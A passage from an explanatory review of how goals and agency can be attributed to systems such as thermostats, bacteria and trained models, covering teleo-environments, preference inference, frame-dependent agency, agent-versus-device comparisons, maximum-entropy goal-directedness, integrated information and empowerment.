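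For a deterministic policy, the proof constructs a world in which success depends on following that policy. Sensor values are random and equally likely. Each step has a ¾ chance of success as long as the system has followed the policy exactly, and the world becomes the doom environment the first time the system departs from it. A system that follows the policy has had at least one success by step $n$ with probability $1 - (1/4)^n$, which exceeds 99.9 per cent after five steps and tends to 1.

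Any other policy has some chance of departing before it succeeds, and so of never succeeding. Suppose there are three possible sensor values, and a system departs only at its second action, and only after one particular first reading. It fails if it gets that reading and has no success on either step, which has a probability of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{48}$. The figure of ¾ is arbitrary, but it can't be 1, because a system certain to have succeeded already could then do anything without reducing its chance of success.

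### Descriptions for the ball, the bacterium and the thermostat

Suppose that at each step an experimenter nudges the ball left or right, or leaves it alone, and records which way it moves before it settles again. The ball's policy is to move in the direction of the last nudge. In its test world, nudges arrive at random, and success is likely on every step until the ball moves in a way that the laws of motion forbid. The ball's policy is the only optimal one in this world. We can therefore say that the ball moves as it does because it believes that any other movement would lower its chance of success.

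The description is even emptier if the observer gives the ball only one possible action, such as "press on the bowl". There is then only one policy, and every teleo-environment specifies it, so the ball is uniquely good at any goal the observer names.

The bacterium tumbles at random, so no teleo-environment specifies its behaviour. It seems wrong that a ball but not a bacterium should have a goal description of its own, which suggests that the theorem doesn't capture what people mean by having a goal. The result also depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. If the tumbles come from molecular collisions inside the cell, an observer who counted those collisions as inputs might find that the policy is deterministic.

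Restricting the policies being compared can also change the result. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember how many have gone by. The driver can only choose a fixed probability $p$ of leaving at each exit. The chance of taking the second exit is $(1-p)p$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, so the single best policy is to toss a coin at each exit. Random tumbling might similarly be the single best policy for a cell with very little memory, but an observer would have to decide how much memory to allow the systems being compared.

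The thermostat also has a test world, but one can give the thermostat a richer description too. In this description, a house warms up when the heater is on and cools down when it is off. Each step has a 1 per cent chance of success while the house is in good order. If the heater stays off after a reading below 19 °C, the pipes freeze, and if it stays on after a reading above 21 °C, the house catches fire. Each change of the switch also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the heater permanently. After any of these accidents, success is impossible. The best policy is therefore to put off each change of the switch until it is unavoidable, as a thermostat does.

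This description doesn't fully specify the thermostat. The temperature in the imagined house never jumps from 18 °C to 22 °C in one step, so a device that responded oddly to such a jump would do equally well. Even so, the house explains more than the test world. The theorist needs a complete copy of the policy to write down the test world, but we can work out the thermostat's policy from a few facts about heaters and pipes. McGregor et al.'s *Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges that its framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge whether one consistent description is better or more natural than another.

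Requiring the system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as new information arrives doesn't rule out silly descriptions, because a policy that is optimal for a teleo-environment stays optimal as both of them evolve. If the theorist updates the imagined world by Bayes' rule after each action and sensor value, the updated world still fits the system's later behaviour. Unusually, the system must always assume it has not yet succeeded. Suppose it can't tell whether it has already succeeded, and it needs action A to succeed again if it has, but action B to succeed if it hasn't. Even if the probability that it has already succeeded is 0.9, the best action is B, because one success is enough and its choice matters only if it hasn't succeeded yet.

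The absent-minded driver is an exception. After the driver passes the first exit, the updated description requires always leaving at the next one, but the driver still leaves only half the time.

### What is left of the objection

The objection that goal-based definitions can't apply to physical systems is false if it means that these systems can't be described as pursuing goals. Once an observer has chosen the inputs and outputs, every system has at least one goal description, and every deterministic system has one that specifies its behaviour completely. However, these descriptions need not be unique or informative.

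The ambiguity is also much worse than for von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, because the theorist doesn't start from a known ranking of preferences. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* points out that very different kinds of teleo-environment can specify the same policy. The same paper calls the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. Any test that sorts systems into agents and devices by their behaviour would need another criterion, such as how plausible each goal is.

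Still, the proofs don't show that a physicist could never derive a goal from a complete physical description. They use only a system's external behaviour, whereas physicists derive temperature from a body's internal state. The papers acknowledge a limitation of looking only at behaviour. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the framework can't distinguish the two beliefs because both describe the same state of the world. Differences in how a system processes information might show up in its delays and errors, but modelling them would take further mathematics.

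### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest description that fits doesn't solve the problem either. They assume that the observer knows the system's policy and its real environment, but not how rational the system is. Because the environment is known, the observer can't explain the policy by strange beliefs about imagined worlds.

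A planner $p$ represents a system's rationality as a rule that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit a system with policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function fits any system when paired with a planner that produces the system's policy $\pi$ whatever the reward function. A thermostat can therefore be described as having the goal of a freezing room, if its planner produces the thermostat's usual behaviour for every reward function.

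Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and construct three degenerate pairs that fit any policy. For the thermostat, they are:

- a planner that always acts like a thermostat, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever a thermostat would do and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever a thermostat would do and 0 for anything else.

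Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function generates it. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats $R$ as $p$ treats $-R$. If $(p, R)$ fits, so does $(-p, -R)$, which adds only two minus signs to the description. Someone who wants warmth and pursues it well is almost exactly as simple to describe as someone who wants cold and pursues it perfectly backwards. By similar reasoning, simplicity gives little support for rejecting the idea that a thermostat wants to get away from 20 °C and believes that its heater cools the room, although simplicity had seemed to be the reason to reject it.

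Armstrong and Mindermann think that the sensible description of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human planning would have to include that difference. This part of their argument is a conjecture that they support with examples but don't prove.

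The results also depend on the programming language, just as universal intelligence depends on its reference machine. The theorem therefore covers only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum can be written in little code. This restriction seems mild, since ordinary programming languages meet it.

The argument is weaker for systems whose parts can be inspected and changed. A chess program keeps its search procedure and its evaluation function in separate parts of memory, so an engineer can replace the evaluation function without changing the search. If the program then plays to lose, this rules out a planner that ignores the reward. The reversed pair is harder to rule out, because a program that gives good positions low scores and searches for the lowest plays exactly like one that gives them high scores and searches for the highest. An engineer would probably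 call these two notations for the same goal.

People often agree about what someone wants, even when that person acts irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a likely goal or as roughly rational behaviour, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. An observer who says what a thermostat wants presumably relies on similar assumptions.

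### Four properties of agency and a choice for each

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, extends the point from goals to agency as a whole. It defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and lists four properties that agency requires, taken largely from an earlier account by Barandiaran and colleagues. The system must be an individual with a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of them. The paper argues that an observer can't check any of these without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine. It calls the four choices, one for each property, a reference frame.

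To illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the agent in a learning program could be the whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is best. The harness around a language model could also be counted as part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

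A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its action, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Making that distinction precise requires a causal model. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, whose method for finding agents in such a model gives different answers depending on which variables the modeller includes.

They start from the familiar problem that some goal fits any behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does, and one can say that a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or Dennett's test of usefulness, to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Adaptation is ambiguous too. One observer may say that a fixed policy adapts because it produces different actions for different readings, while another may say that nothing has adapted because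 the same reading always produces the same action.

Applied to the thermostat, the four choices might look like this.

| Property | A choice under which the thermostat has it | A choice under which it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | the boundary encloses the device | the boundary encloses the house, and the device is only a part |
| Source of action | the action is the position of the switch | the action is heating the room, with energy from the boiler |
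| Goals | a goal counts if it helps a resident predict the device | a goal counts only if the device represents it internally |
| Adaptation | any response to a reading counts | only a change in the switching rule counts |

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame, and that a basic science of agency has to allow for this. They say that their argument is philosophical, and that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

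Some of their supporting claims are also weaker than the conclusion. They claim only that two plausible frames give different answers about the source of action in some cases, and about adaptation in many systems. A bird might still qualify as an agent in every plausible frame, and a rock in none. The boundary is a doubtful example, because moving it may just change which system we are talking about. A ball has a different mass from a ball and bowl together, but this doesn't make mass relative. They anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

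### The comparison with velocity

A quantity can depend on a frame and still be a physical observable, as velocity does. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, their velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Someone on the platform who knows the passenger's velocity $v$ in the train and the train's velocity $u$ can calculate $v + u$ without measuring the passenger again. Observers on the train and the platform also agree on some quantities, such as how quickly two passengers are approaching each other.

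Agency has no such general rule for converting an answer from one frame to another. Even if we know that the thermostat counts as adaptive in one frame, and what counts as adaptation in another, we can't calculate the new answer from the old one. We have to judge the thermostat's policy again. This is partly because Abel and colleagues treat agency as a yes-or-no matter, and a yes contains too little information to convert. They allow that someone could develop a graded version, which might do better.

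Some of the choices have partial conversion rules. If we know how the thermostat and the heater each behave, we can calculate how they behave together, so we can widen the boundary without new measurements. We can't narrow it without them, because many different pairs of parts could produce the same combined behaviour. Similarly, we can convert an atom-by-atom description into "warm or cold", but not the reverse. We can convert between two utility functions in either direction if they differ only in their zero and unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

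Reversing both the planner and the reward is also a conversion, since it turns any description that fits into another that fits equally well. This is a problem for treating goals like velocities. Physicists generally regard what stays the same in every frame as the physical content of a description. If every goal description that fits a system is a legitimate frame, only the system's behaviour stays the same, and the goal is no more physical than the choice of where to put zero on a map.

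Avoiding that conclusion requires ruling out some of the frames. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between them, but suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a way to select frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Two observers who disagreed about a thermostat's goal could then at least compare how well each had predicted its behavior.

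## Testing whether a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanism does

Observers can test whether any goal predicts a thermostat's behaviour better than a description of its switch does. This comparison is the main reply to the objection that attributing goals is trivial. Every system's behaviour fits some goal, but that fit is no reason to attribute the goal if a mechanical description predicts the same behaviour more simply.

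### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this reply into a calculation. They define a device as a rule that gives the next output from past inputs and outputs. An agent has a goal, expressed as a utility function, and usually takes an action that serves it best. Each description gives a probability for each output, so an observer can calculate how likely the observed behaviour is under either description.

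The observer lists possible devices and gives each a prior weight, meaning its probability before any evidence comes in. Averaging over the list gives $M_d$, the probability of the observed outputs if the system is a device. Averaging over a list of goals gives $M_g$, their probability if it is an agent. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

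$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One way to set the weights is to halve them for each additional bit of description, as universal intelligence does for environments. Suppose a system has made 20 moves, and a 12-bit description of its goal gives each move a probability of 0.9. The goal's weight times the probability of the moves is $2^{-12} \times 0.9^{20}$, or about $2^{-15}$. A 30-bit mechanical description that predicts every move with certainty gets $2^{-30}$, so the comparison favours the goal by about 32,000 to 1. If the exact mechanical description takes only 8 bits, the comparison favours the mechanism by about 130 to 1.

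Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples in these terms. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Similarly, the goal of reaching the bottom of the bowl doesn't predict how far the ball will roll past it. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. The third example, the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, only reacts to the current board, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

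### What the grid world showed

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's path, then calculated whether it was better described as a device or an agent. A device's move depends only on what kind of cell is in front of it and which way it last moved, so there are 24 possible situations, each with a preferred move. An agent wants one of the four balloons and takes the shortest route to it, apart from occasional mistakes. Converting their logarithmic scores into odds gives these results.

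| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | device | over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The wasteful trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and the longer path gives more to explain. The random path shows a limitation of the test, since the two probabilities have to add up to 1 even when neither description fits well. "Device" here means only that the device description fits less badly than the goal description.

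Another path heads for one balloon and then turns back towards a different one. If agents must keep a single goal throughout, the odds favour the device description by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the odds favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to 1. The path was the same in both calculations, so the result depended on the observer's assumptions about agents. The wall-following result may be equally fragile, because the triangle might be described as wanting to avoid walls, and that goal wasn't among the four on the list.

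An observer could try to avoid such choices by listing every device that a computer can run and giving shorter ones more weight. But some of those devices contain a planning program and a goal. If the planner in the earlier example takes 10 bits, a 22-bit device makes the same predictions as the 12-bit goal. The odds in favour of the goal can then never exceed about 1,000 to 1, however long the observer watches. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, since planning takes time. But the penalty doesn't apply to an agent's planning, so if every device can be rewritten as an agent, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting each bit of a goal's description as two. For a borderline system like the thermostat, that rule could decide the result. They call the final probability subjective, which seems unavoidable.

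### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two other problems. The behaviour of a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress. And if we judge a system only by what it does, we will give it credit for accidents, such as a rock blocking a pipe because it happens to be exactly the right size.

"Discovering Agents" proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

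The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has enough trials to notice will start choosing left. On the original ice, it will also switch to left if the cheese is usually there.

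Further experiments separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter delivers cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. But it adapts when the cheese is moved, even if nothing further depends on getting it, so the cheese is an end in itself. This method finds the goal by experiment, unlike those in which an observer stipulates a reward.

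By this test the thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent once training has stopped, but the training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It also means a very capable program with fixed weights may not be an agent, however purposeful it looks.

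The chess program is a less clear case. If someone secretly changes the rules so that checkmate loses, the program will keep giving checkmate. If someone also edits the rules in its memory, it will play quite differently. Kenton and colleagues require the experimenter to make the system aware of each change, so an observer has to decide whether editing the memory informs the program or replaces it with a different program.

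Their proof that the procedure finds the right agents and goals assumes that agents maximise expected utility in every situation, and that nothing except an agent's decisions adapts in this way. Without such assumptions, the procedure can identify agents that don't exist. Its results also depend on which variables the modeller includes, as Abel and colleagues noted.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

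MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to prediction but replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. An observer picks a utility function and asks what a system that pursued it would do at each level of competence. For each level, the observer uses the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that much utility, so as not to assume anything else. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

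$$\text{MEG}(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the action and $n$ is the number of available actions. The competence level $\beta$ is zero for random behaviour and infinite for perfect behaviour. For a single decision, $\pi_\beta$ chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility.

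Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The policy that predicts it best also goes there 80 per cent of the time, and gives the mouse's actions an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (1 bit), the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. A system also scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off gets the same score for keeping a room comfortable, and would still get it if it were wired to an air conditioner and always chose wrongly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple correction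 is to make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

The observer must leave a system's own actions out of the goal and choose another target, such as the temperature of the room. Otherwise the measure would be trivial, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

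The observer also has to list the system's options. Suppose there is enough friction that the ball always rolls towards the centre of the bowl. If its options are "towards the centre" and "away from it", and the target is its height, the ball scores 0.69 per step, like the successful mouse. If the observer lists only the movement that the laws of motion allow, the maximum score is zero. As with optimisation power, the result depends on which alternatives the observer lists.

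MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which the agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They made between 10 and 90 per cent of the best policy's moves random, and the score fell towards zero as that share rose. They then kept the policy optimal but enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the target fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it.

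### Experiments with trained models

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure meant to be easier to compute for large models. They compare how likely a policy is to result from two procedures. For example, the first might choose a policy at random, and the second might choose rewards at random and then find a nearly optimal policy for them. The policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. If a classifier gives an 80 per cent probability that the policy came from the second procedure, and the two procedures were equally likely to begin with, the ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

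One experiment used 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. Half had policies that solved for randomly placed rewards, and the other half had random policies. A classifier was trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stays in the same state. Policies that solve for a reward do this less often, and they tend to move to states from which they can reach more of the other states.

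For language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and others from one token chosen at random. They treated this sparser feedback as the more goal-directed case, by analogy with rewards that come rarely and so require planning. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model by their internal activity. When tested on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, it ranked the one-token models as having the sparsest feedback, followed by models trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token. They report an accuracy above 70 per cent for the models trained on every token.

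This shows that the density of feedback has a detectable effect on a model's activity, and that the effect carries over to another set of problems. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because all the models were learning to predict text, and there is no obvious reason why a model that learned from one token should be more goal-directed than one that learned from all of them. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary and acknowledge that it is hard to establish which models are goal-directed.

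### Cheese, or this particular cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property the system has independently of the model.

Their most important argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. If a goal is to make a list of statements true, adding a statement to the list gives a finer goal, and the same behaviour may fit both goals.

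In the cliff experiment, for example, MacDermott and colleagues had a program search for the utility function that gave the highest score, and the score stayed high even as the target grew. The optimal policy heads for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicts it better than the goal of reaching any target square. This is true even though the reward function that produced the policy rewarded reaching any target square.

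Weighting goals by their length gives a partial answer. The 12-bit goal gives each move a probability of 0.9, while a finer, 15-bit goal might predict every move with certainty. After 20 moves, the two are almost equally likely. After 40, the finer goal is about eight times more likely, and the ratio keeps growing. If the finer goal predicts no better, it stays eight times less likely than the simple one. But this test can separate the goals only if the experiment includes situations where they predict different moves, such as a choice of cheeses. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as with most scientific hypotheses.

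Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They think this makes the definition too permissive. The example seems harmless, since MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every policy zero in that case. Their case of two mice who watch each other is more troublesome, because each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

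Looking inside a system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that their weights have no identifying feature in common. They acknowledge that the classifiers may have been inadequate, which seems quite possible. Someone could probably identify each network's task by running it on examples of both, so the weights must contain the information even if those classifiers couldn't find it. Sorting points into two groups is also a weak example of having a goal.

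Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases are harder to dismiss. A mouse, for example, may search for cheese while representing only "something yellow", so its goal depends partly on its surroundings. They recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations instead of trying to identify their goals. They also accept that the existing measures may be useful in practice if people state the assumptions behind them.

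### Goals in a system's own causal structure

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) argues that a goal that helps an observer predict a system may mean nothing to the system itself. The paper describes "animats", simulated creatures that have brains of at most eight on/off elements and evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations included animats that did this perfectly.

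The description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" predicts what these animats do without error, because that was the rule for survival. But their brains differ. In some, signals pass only forwards, from sensors through hidden elements to motors. In six of the 13 populations, the hidden elements also feed back to each other. Albantakis argues that only the brains with feedback contain a unit with a boundary of its own. The test, taken from integrated information theory, is whether every part of a set of elements both affects the rest and depends on it. The measure $\Phi$ is roughly the information lost by cutting the set at its weakest point, and it is zero for a brain without feedback.

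On this view, a goal can matter to a system only if some mechanism within the system's integrated part corresponds to that goal. Even the animats with feedback probably don't meet this condition, because their integrated part has two elements and at most three mechanisms. Albantakis thinks real goals need an enormous number of mechanisms, and leaves open what kind.

This would give physicists a criterion that doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. But a network without feedback could in principle do anything that an integrated one does, given enough elements and time. If so, having its own goals need not change how a system behaves, and no experiment on behaviour could show that the criterion identifies the right systems. Albantakis notes that evolution favoured feedback in harder environments because networks with feedback need fewer elements. That explains why integrated brains are common,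 but it doesn't show that having a goal consists in being integrated.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also look for something intrinsic, but set a lower bar. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but transforms its inputs by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule $\mathcal{T}$ itself changes as a result of the system's own output $R$:

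$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t),$$

where $I$ is the input, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $\mathcal{G}$ is the rule for updating $\mathcal{T}$. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't enough to make something one.

An experimenter can look for signs of each class by feeding a system a regular signal and plotting its output against the input. In simulations, a memoryless switch produced straight lines, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage) repeatedly traced the same loop, and a memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that drifted. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require anyone to specify a goal.

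Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. However, their classes depend on what an observer counts as the rule. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes, but the equation for that change is fixed. If the observer counts the sensitivity as part of the memory, the system has a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Thermostats are also hard to place. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, in Class II. Class II seems right, since the thermostat's switch has one bit of memory.

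### What a bacterium would require

Each method needs some preparation before anyone could apply it to a bacterium in a sugar gradient.

| Method | What an experimenter needs first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents versus devices | a record of sugar levels and tumbles, a model of how swimming changes the sugar level, and weighted lists of rules and goals | the rule may be as short as the goal |
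| Causal test | a way to change the effects of swimming, and enough time for the cell to adapt | one cell may never adapt, though its descendants might |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | a list of actions, a target such as sugar absorbed, and a way to run other policies in the same surroundings | real cells can't follow arbitrary policies, so this probably needs a simulation |
| Classifier for trained models | many examples of cells already labelled as more or less goal-directed | nobody has agreed labels |
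| Integrated causal structure | a division of the cell into elements, and the effect of every combination of their states | 30 on/off elements have over a billion combinations |
| Information-processing class | a controllable sugar signal and a record of the response | the chemical trace could count as memory or as a changing rule |

The bacterium would probably do about as well as the thermostat in the comparison of agents with devices. The rule "tumble less when sugar is rising" is short, and it predicts the random turns, which the goal "get to the sugar" leaves unexplained. In the causal test, an experimenter could move the sugar source so that swimming straight led away from sugar. If the cell kept its old rule, it would fail the test, as the thermostat does. Over many generations, mutants that tumbled at different times might take over, and the lineage would then pass the test.

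Most of these methods also assume that someone has already distinguished the bacterium from the water around it. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tries to derive this distinction from the statistics of a simulated world. Biehl defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, so finding one half makes the other likely to be present. Soap bubbles also fit this definition, so an entity is not necessarily an agent. Biehl worked out examples only for worlds made of two on/off variables, and left the definition of pursuing a goal for later.

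## Measures of control and prediction that use no reward

An experimenter who doesn't know whether a bacterium wants sugar can still measure how much its swimming affects what it senses a few seconds later. Several proposals replace reward with quantities like this. They measure either how many futures are open to a system or how well its present state and actions predict what comes next.

### Empowerment

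In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) objected that engineers have to design a new utility function for every system and task. They argued that sugar around a bacterium, status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello already valued mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting moves isn't enough in general, because different actions may have the same result and the result of an action may be uncertain.

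Empowerment instead measures how much difference a system's actions can make to its own later sensor readings. If $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S$ is the sensor state after the last of them, then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. Engineers call this quantity a channel capacity, the most information a signal can carry through a noisy line. Here the actions are the signal sent and the sensor reading is the signal received.

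Suppose an agent on a grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put, and always senses which square it is on. In the open, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, show that in any world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

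Noise lowers empowerment. An agent with two actions has 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1 if each action has the opposite of its intended effect one time in ten. Empowerment is zero if the actions have no effect or if the agent never senses their effects. For example, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but that ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result.

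Empowerment calculated over longer sequences of actions depends on more of the surroundings. In a 10-by-10 maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means that an agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where it starts. Squares with high values also tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so in this case a local calculation indicates how central a square is. This doesn't hold in general, because nothing more than five steps away affects the calculation.

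The empowerment calculation assumes that the agent could take any action, and ignores what it usually does. A grandmaster and a beginner in the same chess position therefore have the same empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising policy as a device for scoring a state, not a model of behaviour, and notes that the formula contains no goal variable. Klyubin and colleagues offered empowerment as a guide for behaviour and evolution, and did not define intelligence by it. A definition of intelligence based on empowerment would have to add something, such as how well a system reaches states of high empowerment.

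### Who chooses the sensors, the actions and the horizon

Calculating empowerment doesn't require naming a goal, but it does require specifying what counts as a sensor. Turning a page with your left hand or your right produces the same reading on a sensor that registers only the page, but different readings on one that also registers your hands. Klyubin and colleagues answer that one should use whatever the agent itself perceives. A biologist can determine this for a bacterium by finding out which chemicals its receptors detect. That is an improvement on reward-based measures, because no similar investigation would show whether the bacterium's reward is sugar, survival or offspring.

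Klyubin and colleagues put a box in a grid world and calculated an agent's five-step empowerment in four versions of it. When the agent could push the box and sense where it was, empowerment was highest near the box, because different routes to the same square left the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, every square had the same value. An immovable box lowered the values around it, whether or not the agent could sense it. A designer can therefore get an agent to approach a box it can push by adding a sensor for the box, without specifying a reward.

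*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor matrix to select the parts of the future state that "the agent seeks to control". Selecting them is close to specifying a goal, although it identifies only which variables matter, not which of their values are better.

Klyubin and colleagues also used simulated evolution to choose an agent's sensors. They placed the agent in a grid with a signal source and kept the sensor layouts that gave the most empowerment over four steps. Near the source, the best sensors registered roughly where the agent was, and far from it they registered only the direction of the source. But they had limited each sensor to 20 sampling points, and the best result near the source, 4.32 bits, is $\log_2 20$, the most such a sensor can register.

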